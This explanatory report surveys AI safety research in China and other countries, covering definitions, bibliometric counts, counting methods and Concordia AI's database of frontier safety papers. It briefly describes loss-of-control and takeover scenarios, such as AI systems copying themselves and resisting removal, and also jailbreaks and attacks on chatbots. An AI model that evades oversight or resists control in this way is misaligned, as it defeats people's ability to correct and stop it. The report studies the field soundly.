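# AI safety research outside the United States and United Kingdom: papers, institutions and researchers' views on catastrophic risk

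## What counts as AI safety research, and as research from another country

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Part of it concerns faults in systems already in use, such as a lending model that treats applicants unfairly or an image classifier that a few altered pixels can fool. Another part concerns more capable systems that people might one day be unable to stop. The field took shape mainly in the United States and Britain, but researchers elsewhere, especially in China, now publish a growing share of the work. Estimates of that share depend on what one counts as safety research and how one assigns papers to countries. Claims about what those researchers fear also depend on which catastrophe the speaker has in mind.

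Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, trace the worry about uncontrollable machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, two Britons and an American. AI safety became a paid field of work much later, largely because donors funded it. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast series *Nathan Goes to China*, the host, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, argues that nearly all of Western AI safety grew out of small non-profits in which a few people persuaded a wealthy patron to back an unpopular idea. That understates the companies' role, but the donors' influence is easy to find. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* sorts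 safety papers using categories drawn from an Open Philanthropy fellowship and from a 2018 essay by researchers at DeepMind, the London laboratory. Some of the categories used to measure the field therefore come from the same group of people and institutions that built it. In China, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the first interest to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and the work became based in universities.

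The distribution of safety research across countries matters because capable models no longer come only from the United States and United Kingdom. In June 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had models in the top ten of a widely watched chatbot leaderboard, though the top five were American (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, *China x AI Reference list*, 2025). Chinese developers also release many of their strongest models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these files, so any weakness in a model's safeguards remains in the copies people have downloaded. In September 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, devoted an issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, to whether releasing open weights is safe. The host of The Cognitive Revolution judges that Chinese companies' safeguards are currently weaker than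 those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the gap between Chinese companies and the remaining American ones is much smaller. According to a second analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's technical standards for AI are likely to affect the technology worldwide because Chinese companies develop so much of it.

### Broad and frontier safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, has published a broad definition of AI safety research that analysts have used to count papers by country. Its *How we define AI safety tools* describes such research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Where designers have not said what they intend, the Observatory's staff assume that nobody wants what a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a credit-scoring system that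 discriminates illegally counts as having gone wrong.

The definition includes robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring, and alignment (making AI systems act on human values and intentions). It usually excludes general improvements in accuracy, philosophical work on what fairness is, most work on public policy and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. It also excludes polls of researchers, so a survey that asks scientists how likely they think human extinction is would not count as a safety paper. Other broad definitions cover different topics. The first *International AI Safety Report*, of January 2025, covered privacy, for example. Two "broad" totals can therefore differ only because their definitions do.

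Frontier safety research is narrower. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) collected only papers on the most capable general-purpose models and on specialised systems in dangerous domains such as bioengineering. It sorted them into alignment, robustness, monitoring and what it called systemic safety, which includes scientific misuse and cyberattacks. It left out autonomous weapons and the protection of AI companies' own data and model files. It also left out papers on smaller models, even those plainly relevant to safety, because it wanted a dataset with clear boundaries.

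A paper on bias in credit scoring is therefore safety research only in the broad sense. A paper that tests large language models for power-seeking, as researchers at Tianjin University did with their OpenEval benchmark, is safety research in both the broad and narrow senses. Harder cases depend on the model studied rather than the method. An attack that fools a small image classifier is broad safety research, but Concordia AI's frontier set includes a paper in which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI tried image attacks on GPT-4V and Bard, chatbots from OpenAI and Google that could read pictures. The threshold for frontier models also changes over time. By 2024, Concordia AI already classed GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, as below the frontier.

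Even people who share a definition apply it differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its article database describes how staff labelled 2,806 papers by hand as safety research or not. CSET colleagues independently labelled 256 of them a second time, and the two sets of labels agreed in 75 per cent of cases. The staff used the labels to help build a statistical classifier, which they then ran on the rest of the literature. In a test against human judgement, the classifier found 79.8 per cent of the papers that people had called safety research, and 73.1 per cent of the papers it flagged were correct. Roughly a quarter of the papers in a total are therefore likely to be false alarms, and about a fifth of the real ones are missing. These errors partly cancel in a worldwide total, but they may not in a comparison between countries if one country's researchers write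 more of the borderline papers.

In English, the scope of "AI safety" has both widened and narrowed. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* describes the term as having widened from existential risk to matters such as bias, which annoyed some in the field while others approved. Bengio and his co-authors covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright in the 2025 edition of their report, then narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

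### Extinction, takeover, loss of control and misuse

Someone who calls an AI catastrophe likely may mean any of several events, which the everyday phrase "AI risk" doesn't distinguish. Extinction is the death of all humans, whatever the cause. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes. People could survive a takeover, perhaps even comfortably, but permanently lose their say over the future.

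Loss of control is a wider idea than takeover. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copied itself across the world's servers and resisted every attempt to remove it would fit that description even if it ruled no one. Some experts find the most severe outcomes, the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, credible. Others consider them implausible, because they expect either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. For such a scenario to occur, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, all at the same time. Bengio and colleagues set aside a slower, "passive" form, in which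 societies rely on AI for so many decisions that people gradually lose control without any system working to undermine it.

Misuse occurs when a person who wants to do harm uses an AI system, and the system does what that person asks. If a model helped a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the result could be mass death, conceivably even extinction, even though nobody had lost control of the model. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since somebody might deliberately instruct a system to escape human oversight.

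These distinctions matter when reading both surveys and speeches. A researcher can consistently give a low probability of extinction and a much higher one of losing control, but the two answers would look like disagreement if an analyst pooled them as "catastrophe". Officials also blur the terms. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, spoke of human control and of "red lines" against existential risks in the same answer at Davos in January 2024. Xi Jinping called for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. Sceptics suspect that he meant the state's control over society. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found that reading incomplete rather than wrong. Concern about loss of control also need not mean urgency. Issue 24 of the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank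 acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because its analysts thought it unlikely in the near term.

### The two meanings of *anquan*

Translation adds a further ambiguity. English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, which is about preventing harm from AI systems, from AI security, which is about protecting those systems against attack and theft. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). Concordia AI writes "safety/security" where the context does not settle the meaning. In *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, CSET's translation of a Chinese technical document, the translators explain that they chose "safety" in most places, although the document's own English title uses "security".

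The national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's English version of its full title includes the phrase "Basic Safety Requirements". As Alex Colville explains in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the standard names 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. In American laboratories, AI safety often means work on dangerous capabilities or models that deceive their testers. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least once a month. This kind of testing is called red-teaming, a term Western laboratories also use for probing a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

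Colville also looked at sample questions that one of the drafting bodies had helped to write. They treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a matter of national unity. When the China Media Project's staff asked models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both gave a stock reply about the government's work for ethnic minorities and named no programmes. By the logic of the sample questions, those replies are safe. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research which found that political requirements have become increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

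Analysts disagree about how far this undermines talk of a shared agenda. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign that developers in China and the West agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville answers that ten of the 17 contributed to the standard, so the pledge probably uses "safety" in the same sense. His evidence is strong on the requirements for launching a model in China but weaker on what Chinese scientists study, because a company that filters political content for the regulator can also employ people who worry about deception by AI models.

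Some Chinese documents contain both. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, introduces a report whose authors come from a government think tank, an industry alliance and two ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security. The report covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), software vulnerabilities and the 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content that a news platform blocked. It also lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. A paper with *anquan* in its title could be about any of these topics, so classifying it requires reading its contents.

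### Which country a paper belongs to

Counts of research by country almost always go by the author's employer. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a paper counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. Citizenship and birthplace don't matter. Papers that a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford University count as American even if she later moves to Tsinghua University, where her new papers will count as Chinese. When Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, its founding board included a European professor who was about to move to Beijing. Any paper on which that professor lists a Beijing employer will count as Chinese.

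The rule works well for questions about institutions, such as which universities build up expertise and which governments could use it. It is a poor measure of a country's talent and a worse measure of opinion, because a country's papers include work by foreigners and omit work by its citizens abroad.

When a paper has authors in more than one country, the Almanac counts it as one full paper for each country, however many of the authors work there. This is called whole counting; fractional counting would divide the paper among the countries. Under whole counting, a paper by one author at Tsinghua and one at Berkeley adds to both the American 21 per cent and the Chinese 12 per cent of English-language safety papers for 2019–2024 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* data.

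Companies with laboratories abroad are hard to assign to a country. Concordia AI placed a ByteDance team among the 11 most important Chinese groups in frontier safety, but left ByteDance off its map of those groups because researchers in the United States had done the work. The same list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. The Emerging Technology Observatory's staff take an organisation's country from a public register of research institutions where they can, so the country assigned to such a laboratory may depend on whether it has an entry separate from its parent's. Hong Kong is also hard to classify, since the Observatory treats any territory with its own international country code as a country, whereas Concordia AI's report on China includes work from the University of Hong Kong. The Observatory's staff could not identify a country for 28 per cent of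 the distinct organisations in its database.

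## How many safety papers each country publishes

The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 English-language AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. No other country reaches 3,000. The count uses the Observatory's broad definition of safety research. The ranking of the United States first and China second is fairly reliable, but their exact shares are much less so, because the Observatory has revised its data heavily since 2024.

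| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Papers in the most-cited tenth | Portion of the country's papers in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
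| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | under 100 | under 9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | under 100 | under 11% |

The last column is a calculation from the Observatory's figures.

India's growth rate is high mainly because it started with so few papers. Its output rose almost sixteenfold but totaled only 2,327 papers over six years, so Indian researchers can't have published more than about 140 in 2019. China's growth is more meaningful because its base was larger. Chinese output in 2024 was 4.65 times that of 2019, while American output was 1.66 times as large, so China's output relative to America's rose by a factor of 2.8 in five years. If both countries grew at a steady rate, the totals imply about 460 Chinese and 1,500 American papers in 2019, and about 2,100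 and 2,500 in 2024. These yearly figures are rough estimates, but they suggest that the American lead was smaller by 2024 than the six-year totals imply.

### How the Observatory counts

The count starts from a corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles, which the Observatory's staff assemble from five databases: The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. The same paper often appears in several databases, so software treats two records as one paper if they share, for example, a title and an abstract, or a title and a year.

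A first model then picks out the AI papers. The staff trained it on the subject tags that authors give their preprints, and it works only on papers from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract. A second model picks the safety papers from these. To build it, the staff combined their hand-labelled papers with 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and wrote 83 rules for guessing whether a paper was about safety. Most rules matched keywords, text patterns or dates, and 14 used groups of similarly worded papers. The staff then trained a simple statistical classifier on the rough labels the rules produced.

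If a rule treats recent papers as more likely to be about safety, some of the measured growth in safety papers comes from the rule itself. The effect would apply to every country but would favour those whose papers are mostly recent, like China and India. The Observatory's published accuracy figures don't show how large the effect is.

The last step, which links authors' employers to countries, leaves some papers without a country and assigns others to the wrong one. The shares of the ten countries in the table add up to about 57 per cent of the safety papers, even with joint papers counted more than once, so at least two-fifths of the papers have no recorded author in any of the ten. Some of those come from places such as Singapore and South Korea, but many probably have no recorded country. Since the shares appear to be percentages of all papers, including the unlinked ones, most countries'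 true shares are likely to be higher than the printed ones.

The language limit affects China most. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, so its Almanac covers only papers with English titles or abstracts. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) also notes that many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying databases, so even papers with English abstracts can be left out. Only about 3 per cent of the abstracts in the corpus are in Chinese.

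The data don't show how many Chinese safety papers the count missed. For China to match the United States over the six years, the count would have to be missing about 5,000, equal to three-quarters of the number it found. That is conceivable under such a broad definition of safety research. An omission on that scale is less likely for research on frontier models, because scientists who want their work considered at the main machine-learning conferences write in English.

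### Why the American share fell from 40 to 21 per cent

The American share of AI safety papers appears to have fallen sharply across the Emerging Technology Observatory's successive releases. *The state of global AI safety research* put it at 40 per cent in April 2024, *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30 per cent a year later, and the Observatory's current figure is 21 per cent. China's share was 12 per cent each time.

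| Years covered | All safety papers | American share | Chinese share | American share of most-cited tenth | Chinese share of most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of the fall cannot be real. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American papers for 2018–2023, compared with 11,829 for 2019–2024. The later period only drops 2018 and adds 2024, so if the data had otherwise stayed the same, American researchers would have published about 1,700 fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018. But in the same tables, American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The Observatory must therefore have removed or reassigned papers that it had earlier credited to the United States.

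The Emerging Technology Observatory's own announcements support this. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for identifying authors' employers, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the corpus and corrected others. Some publication counts fell as a result. The Observatory also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database that was one of six sources at the time of CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. That removed about 7 per cent of publications, but the loss was fairly even across regions, so it should have lowered the American count without much changing the American share. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the corrected affiliations.

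The earlier drop in the American share, from 40 to 30 per cent, is harder to explain. The total rose by about 15,000 papers between those two releases, but the American, Chinese and European counts together rose by only about 5,700. The share that the United States lost therefore did not go to China or Europe. The rest of the increase must have come from other countries or, perhaps more often, from authors whose country the databases did not record. The Observatory's staff warned at the time that their numbers were "fuzzy estimates", and that a small shift between American and European authors might mean nothing.

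The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* put the US share of all AI research at 18 per cent for 2017–2022. The current figure is 14 per cent, a much smaller fall than in safety research. The reason for the difference is unclear. Safety researchers may rely more on preprints, whose records often list names without employers, but this is a guess, and the Observatory has not said how much each change contributed.

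The relative decline in American output is still real. In the current release, which applies one method to every year, American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. France had the next slowest growth, at 109 per cent. These growth rates are a far better guide to the trend than a comparison of 40 with 21, because they come from a single release.

### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

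China publishes far more AI papers than the United States but ranks second in safety papers because a smaller share of its research concerns safety. In 2024 Semafor reported that 5 per cent of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 concerned safety, compared with 1 per cent in China. People still quote that five-to-one ratio, but it is out of date. The Emerging Technology Observatory now gives totals for all AI research in 2019–2024, so the shares can be recalculated.

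| Country | All AI papers, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI papers | Safety papers as a share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 119% | 1.5% |
| United States | 261,681 | 35% | 4.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 212% | 1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 48% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 43% | 3.9% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 14% | 1.6% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 43% | 3.4% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 70% | 2.5% |
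| France | 40,424 | 11% | 2.9% |

The ratio between the United States and China is now about three to one. The same calculation gives about 3 per cent worldwide, compared with 2 per cent in the Observatory's earlier posts.

Safety's share of Chinese AI papers roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, because safety papers grew much faster than AI papers in general. In the United States the share rose by about a quarter. Assuming steady growth, the Chinese share went from about 0.9 to 1.9 per cent and the American share from about 4 to 5 per cent. By that estimate, the American share was about two and a half times the Chinese share in 2024, a lower ratio than the six-year averages give.

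Missing Chinese-language papers affect these shares less than the raw counts, because they reduce both the safety total and the AI total. They distort the shares only if authors writing in Chinese devote more or less of their work to safety than those writing in English.

However, a low share is weak evidence that a country's researchers don't care about safety, because the share also depends on what else they publish. State Grid, the company that runs most of China's electricity network, published 1,834 AI papers in these years, more than Nvidia did. A paper on using machine learning to predict the load on a power line adds to China's AI total and so lowers its safety share. The Observatory's staff have also found that Chinese researchers concentrate more than Americans on computer vision and robotics. Part of the gap with the United States therefore reflects how much applied AI research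 Chinese institutions produce.

### Whole and fractional counts of a joint paper

All these totals use whole counting. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counting instead and illustrates the difference with a paper by six people, four of whom work in the United States, one in China and one in France.

Under whole counting, the United States, China and France each receive 1, so a single paper adds 3 to the sum of the national totals. Hung's fractional method gives the United States 4/6, China 1/6 and France 1/6, which add up to 1. The American contribution is then four times the Chinese one rather than equal to it. Some analysts divide credit equally among countries instead of authors, which would give each of the three a third.

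Whole counting measures how many papers a country's institutions contributed to, and fractional counting estimates how much of the work they did, so neither method is simply correct. Even then, a scientist with posts in both Beijing and Boston has to be counted somewhere, and Hung acknowledges that the result depends on how the database recorded the person's employers.

The choice of counting method is unlikely to change which country comes first. Suppose that 1,000 of the safety papers each had equal numbers of American and Chinese authors. Fractional counting would take 500 credits from each country, leaving the United States with 11,329 and China with 6,272. The American total would rise slightly, from 1.75 to 1.81 times the Chinese one. The method could matter more lower in the ranking, where fewer than 300 papers separate Germany, Britain and India, and a country whose researchers often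 write with foreigners could easily lose a place.

For AI research as a whole, Hung finds that China's fractional share rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025, well above the Emerging Technology Observatory's 25 per cent. Hung's figure is for a single, later year and uses a narrower definition of AI, so the difference cannot be attributed to the counting rule. A fractional count of safety papers is feasible because the Observatory has released its safety labels for use with OpenAlex, an open database. It also publishes figures on cross-border research in AI safety.

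### Citations and the leading institutions

People often respond to China's rising output by saying that the papers are not very good. Quality is usually judged by how often other researchers cite a paper. In a 2024 post, the Observatory defined its most-cited group as the tenth of papers with the most citations in each publication year. The current numbers fit that definition, since 1,643 American papers make up 30 per cent of the group. That implies a total of about 5,500 papers, or about a tenth of the 56,000 safety papers.

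About 13.9 per cent of American safety papers and 13.5 per cent of Chinese ones reach the highly cited group. That difference is too small to mean anything when roughly a quarter of the papers in the count may not be about safety. For all AI research, the shares are 16.4 per cent for the United States and 13.0 per cent for China, so the American advantage in AI generally is almost absent in safety research. India's rate of 4.3 per cent is much lower, which suggests that the surge in its output has so far had little influence on other researchers.

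American safety papers, however, have more citations on average than Chinese ones, 48.1 compared with 35.5. Some of the gap exists because more of the American papers are old and have had longer to collect citations. The most-cited group avoids that problem by comparing papers only with others from the same year. But the United States also produces more of the very highly cited papers. Within the most-cited group, American papers average 235 citations and Chinese papers 172. Google's 119 papers in the group average 540. Leaving out all of Google's safety papers would cut the overall American average from 48 to about 43, so Google accounts for a good part of the American lead but not all of it.

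Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to quality. A benchmark that hundreds of teams use will collect more citations than a careful negative result. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* reports that some analysts question whether China's highly cited papers are well respected internationally. A research community as large as China's or the United States' can push up its own citation counts without anyone abroad reading its papers. The Observatory's safety tables don't separate domestic citations from foreign ones, so the near-equality between the two countries doesn't show how well respected either country's papers are abroad.

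Australia has the highest rate in the table, at 19.4 per cent. Singapore published too few papers to make the top ten by volume, but 165 of them, more than 17 per cent, are in the most-cited group. Whole counting may inflate both rates, since a widely cited paper counts in full for Singapore even if only one of its authors is based there.

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most safety papers, 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state network of research institutes, with 494. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley each published between 400 and 460. The Technical University of Munich, with 340, is the only European institution in the top ten. Tsinghua has the most papers in the most-cited group, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. That is a quarter of Tsinghua's safety papers and a fifth of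 Carnegie Mellon's, but Carnegie Mellon's papers in the group average more than twice as many citations. In the release covering 2018–2023, Tsinghua ranked fifth by volume and was the only non-American institution in the top ten. Its rise may be partly real, but the new system for identifying employers affected the counts for universities as well as countries.

Google and Microsoft published the most papers of any company, with 363 and 326. The top ten also includes the Chinese companies Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76), and Germany's Robert Bosch (93). OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, though both do a great deal of safety research. Much of what such companies learn stays internal or appears in blog posts, which a count of papers largely misses.

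### What a narrower definition changes

The breadth of the definition may be the most serious objection to using these numbers to gauge work on catastrophic risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a much stricter count. Researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The model put work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability into separate categories and used the label "AI safety" only for work on frontier models and misalignment.

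It found 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, about one for every hundred in the Observatory's count for the same years. The difference in definitions explains only part of this gap, because the smaller count also covers just three conferences and leaves out preprints, workshops and journals. Even so, most of the Observatory's 56,000 papers are probably about something other than loss of control.

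The stricter count also runs later than the Observatory's data, into 2026. Of its 2,328 papers, 1,743 date from 2025 or 2026. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 4.2 per cent in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. If safety research elsewhere grew at a similar pace, the Observatory's data stop just as the field's fastest growth began.

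A narrower definition could also change the balance between countries, since their researchers specialise in different topics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising an earlier study, reports that the United States led in papers on robustness and interpretability (research into how models reach their outputs), while Chinese researchers were increasingly studying robustness and Europeans had long been active in interpretability. In the conference count, interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, and adversarial robustness has 298. A country ranking based on those papers might therefore favour the United States and Europe more than the broad count does, but the LessWrong post doesn't break them down by country. Concordia AI's frontier count covers only China and requires a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, which is stricter than the Observatory's requirement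 of a single author.

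## Frontier safety papers from Chinese institutions

The main count of frontier safety research in China comes from a database of papers compiled by Concordia AI. It held more than 700 papers published between April 2023 and November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Output rose from about seven papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month in mid-2026. The database covers far less than the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, but it focuses much more closely on research relevant to catastrophic risk.

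### How Concordia AI chooses papers

Concordia AI's database includes papers on frontier models to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, it accepts preprints as well as published papers. The database therefore picks up new work quickly but includes some papers that have not been peer reviewed.

The Observatory credits a paper to China if at least one author has a Chinese employer, which a computer can check. Concordia AI's own researchers judge whether a contribution is "substantial". If a paper has nine authors at Stanford and one junior author at Tsinghua, the Observatory credits it to both the United States and China, whereas Concordia AI might reasonably leave it out.

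Concordia AI's researchers also sort the papers by subject, using categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. They identify the groups behind the papers from the last two or three names on each one, which in computer science usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. Concordia AI calls these people "anchor" authors. A group counts as a key safety group if at least one member has been an anchor author on three or more papers in the database, so a laboratory where ten people each supervised two papers would not qualify.

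Concordia AI named 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, when it raised its standard for inclusion. It dropped five for lack of recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. By December 2024 the number had reached 24. Concordia AI suggested that more Chinese researchers might be making frontier safety their main focus, since the number of groups had doubled while monthly output held steady. The increase could also be due to the longer period covered by the database, which included about 13 months of papers in May and 20 in December. Supervisors therefore had more time to reach three papers, even if none of them had changed focus.

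Concordia AI also promotes the field that it counts, so it benefits if people abroad believe that Chinese safety research is flourishing. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the organisation's research, Kwan Yee Ng describes it as a social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Its staff briefed more than a dozen organisations abroad on their 2023 report, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. In 2026 it joined the AI safety working group of TC260, one of China's most important AI standards bodies. It also wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and that laboratory's papers are in the database.

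There are reasons not to dismiss the count despite this. Concordia AI has published findings that make the field look weaker, such as the shortage of interpretability research and the flat output of 2024. Its website also lists the papers individually, so sceptics can check and recount them. Any bias would most likely come from decisions about borderline papers, and it would inflate the total more than the trend as long as the staff applied the same standard throughout.

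### Growth since 2023

| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Concordia AI |
| January to November 2025 | about 40 (estimate) | calculated from totals given by Concordia AI |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

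The 2025 figure of roughly 40 papers a month is an estimate from the database's total of 700. About 280 of those papers came out earlier, at seven a month in the last nine months of 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. That leaves about 420 for the first eleven months of 2025. The true rate could be lower if Concordia AI has since added older papers that it had missed.

At the end of 2024, Concordia AI's analysts thought interest might have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. If the estimate for 2025 is roughly right, output instead doubled within a year. The mid-2026 figure comes from the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who read it on a website that Concordia AI released in July 2026 with a new edition of its report on Chinese AI safety.

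The host describes the rise as more than tenfold, starting from "a couple papers a month" in 2023. Concordia AI's average for that year was about seven a month, which makes the increase seven to nine times. He also asked AI chatbots how many safety papers come out of the English-speaking countries each month, and got estimates from 50 to a few hundred. He took this to mean that American output is several times larger than Chinese output, but not ten times. The estimates can't support even that comparison, because they vary so widely and came with the caveat that the answer depends on what one counts.

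Some of the growth would have happened without any new concern about catastrophe. Large language models have become the standard thing to experiment on, so a scientist who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 enters the database by changing targets. The field has also been expanding quickly worldwide. In the count of three leading conferences described earlier, three times as many safety papers date from 2025 and 2026 as from the previous six years combined. Chinese researchers are part of that expansion, but the database alone cannot show whether their output is growing faster than the field's.

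### Why the broad count is so much larger

The Emerging Technology Observatory found 6,772 Chinese safety papers from 2019 to 2024, or about 94 a month. Comparing this average with Concordia AI's 50 to 60 frontier safety papers a month does not show that more than half of Chinese safety research concerns frontier models, because the two figures cover different years. The Observatory's average includes 2019, when Chinese output was less than a quarter of its 2024 level, and Concordia AI's latest figure comes from 2026.

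If output grew steadily, the Observatory's totals imply about 2,100 Chinese safety papers in 2024, or 175 a month. Concordia AI counted 18 frontier safety papers a month that year, or about one in ten Chinese safety papers by this estimate.

The proportion has probably risen since. The Observatory's figures stop at 2024, but if the broad count kept growing at its earlier rate of about 36 per cent a year, it would reach about 320 papers a month in 2026. Concordia AI's 50 to 60 would be about a sixth of that.

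Most of the difference comes from research on smaller or more specialised systems, which Concordia AI leaves out. The Observatory also counts more papers because its authorship rule is looser and its classifier includes some by mistake. Some papers may appear only in Concordia AI's database, which includes work on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes.

Even the smaller count overstates the amount of research on loss of control. A paper on watermarking text from a large model counts as frontier safety research, but it has little to do with whether people could stop a system that resisted them. Nobody has published a count of Chinese papers on loss of control alone, and such papers are probably a minority of Concordia AI's list.

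### What the papers study

Alignment was the most common subject in the spring of 2024, and alignment and robustness together dominated that year's output. Much of the alignment research aims to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Other alignment research includes Yang Yaodong's work at Peking University on how to align AI with society as well as with individual users, and a Tianjin University study of whether developers can control a model's values consistently across languages. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory built FLAMES, a benchmark that tests for both standard principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

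Chinese teams have also tried to prevent people from retraining models to remove their safeguards, a particular risk with open weights because anyone can download them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) describes a defence from South China University of Technology that trains a model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant. A request for bomb-making instructions might produce instructions for making coffee. If someone then retrains the model for harmful purposes, it loses its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it much less useful to the attacker. A team from Peking and Tsinghua universities instead used unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from the model, and they report that later retraining cannot recover it. Both teams found that their methods outperformed the alternatives they tested.

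Robustness papers cover jailbreaks, misleading images and, increasingly, robots. One group showed in November 2025 that altered inputs could make robot-control models fail, and in April 2026 it presented a training method that reduced these failures. The host of The Cognitive Revolution considers the robotics work a little more distinctively Chinese than the rest.

Until early 2024, Chinese benchmarks mostly covered toxicity, bias and forbidden content. Tests for dangerous capabilities then became more common. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has more than 200 questions on subjects that include cyberattacks, psychological manipulation, and biological and chemical harm. A later issue of AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In AI for science, a team that included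 researchers from Peking University and Stanford found major safety flaws in widely used protein design models, and researchers at Zhejiang University developed a way to make such models less likely to generate harmful proteins.

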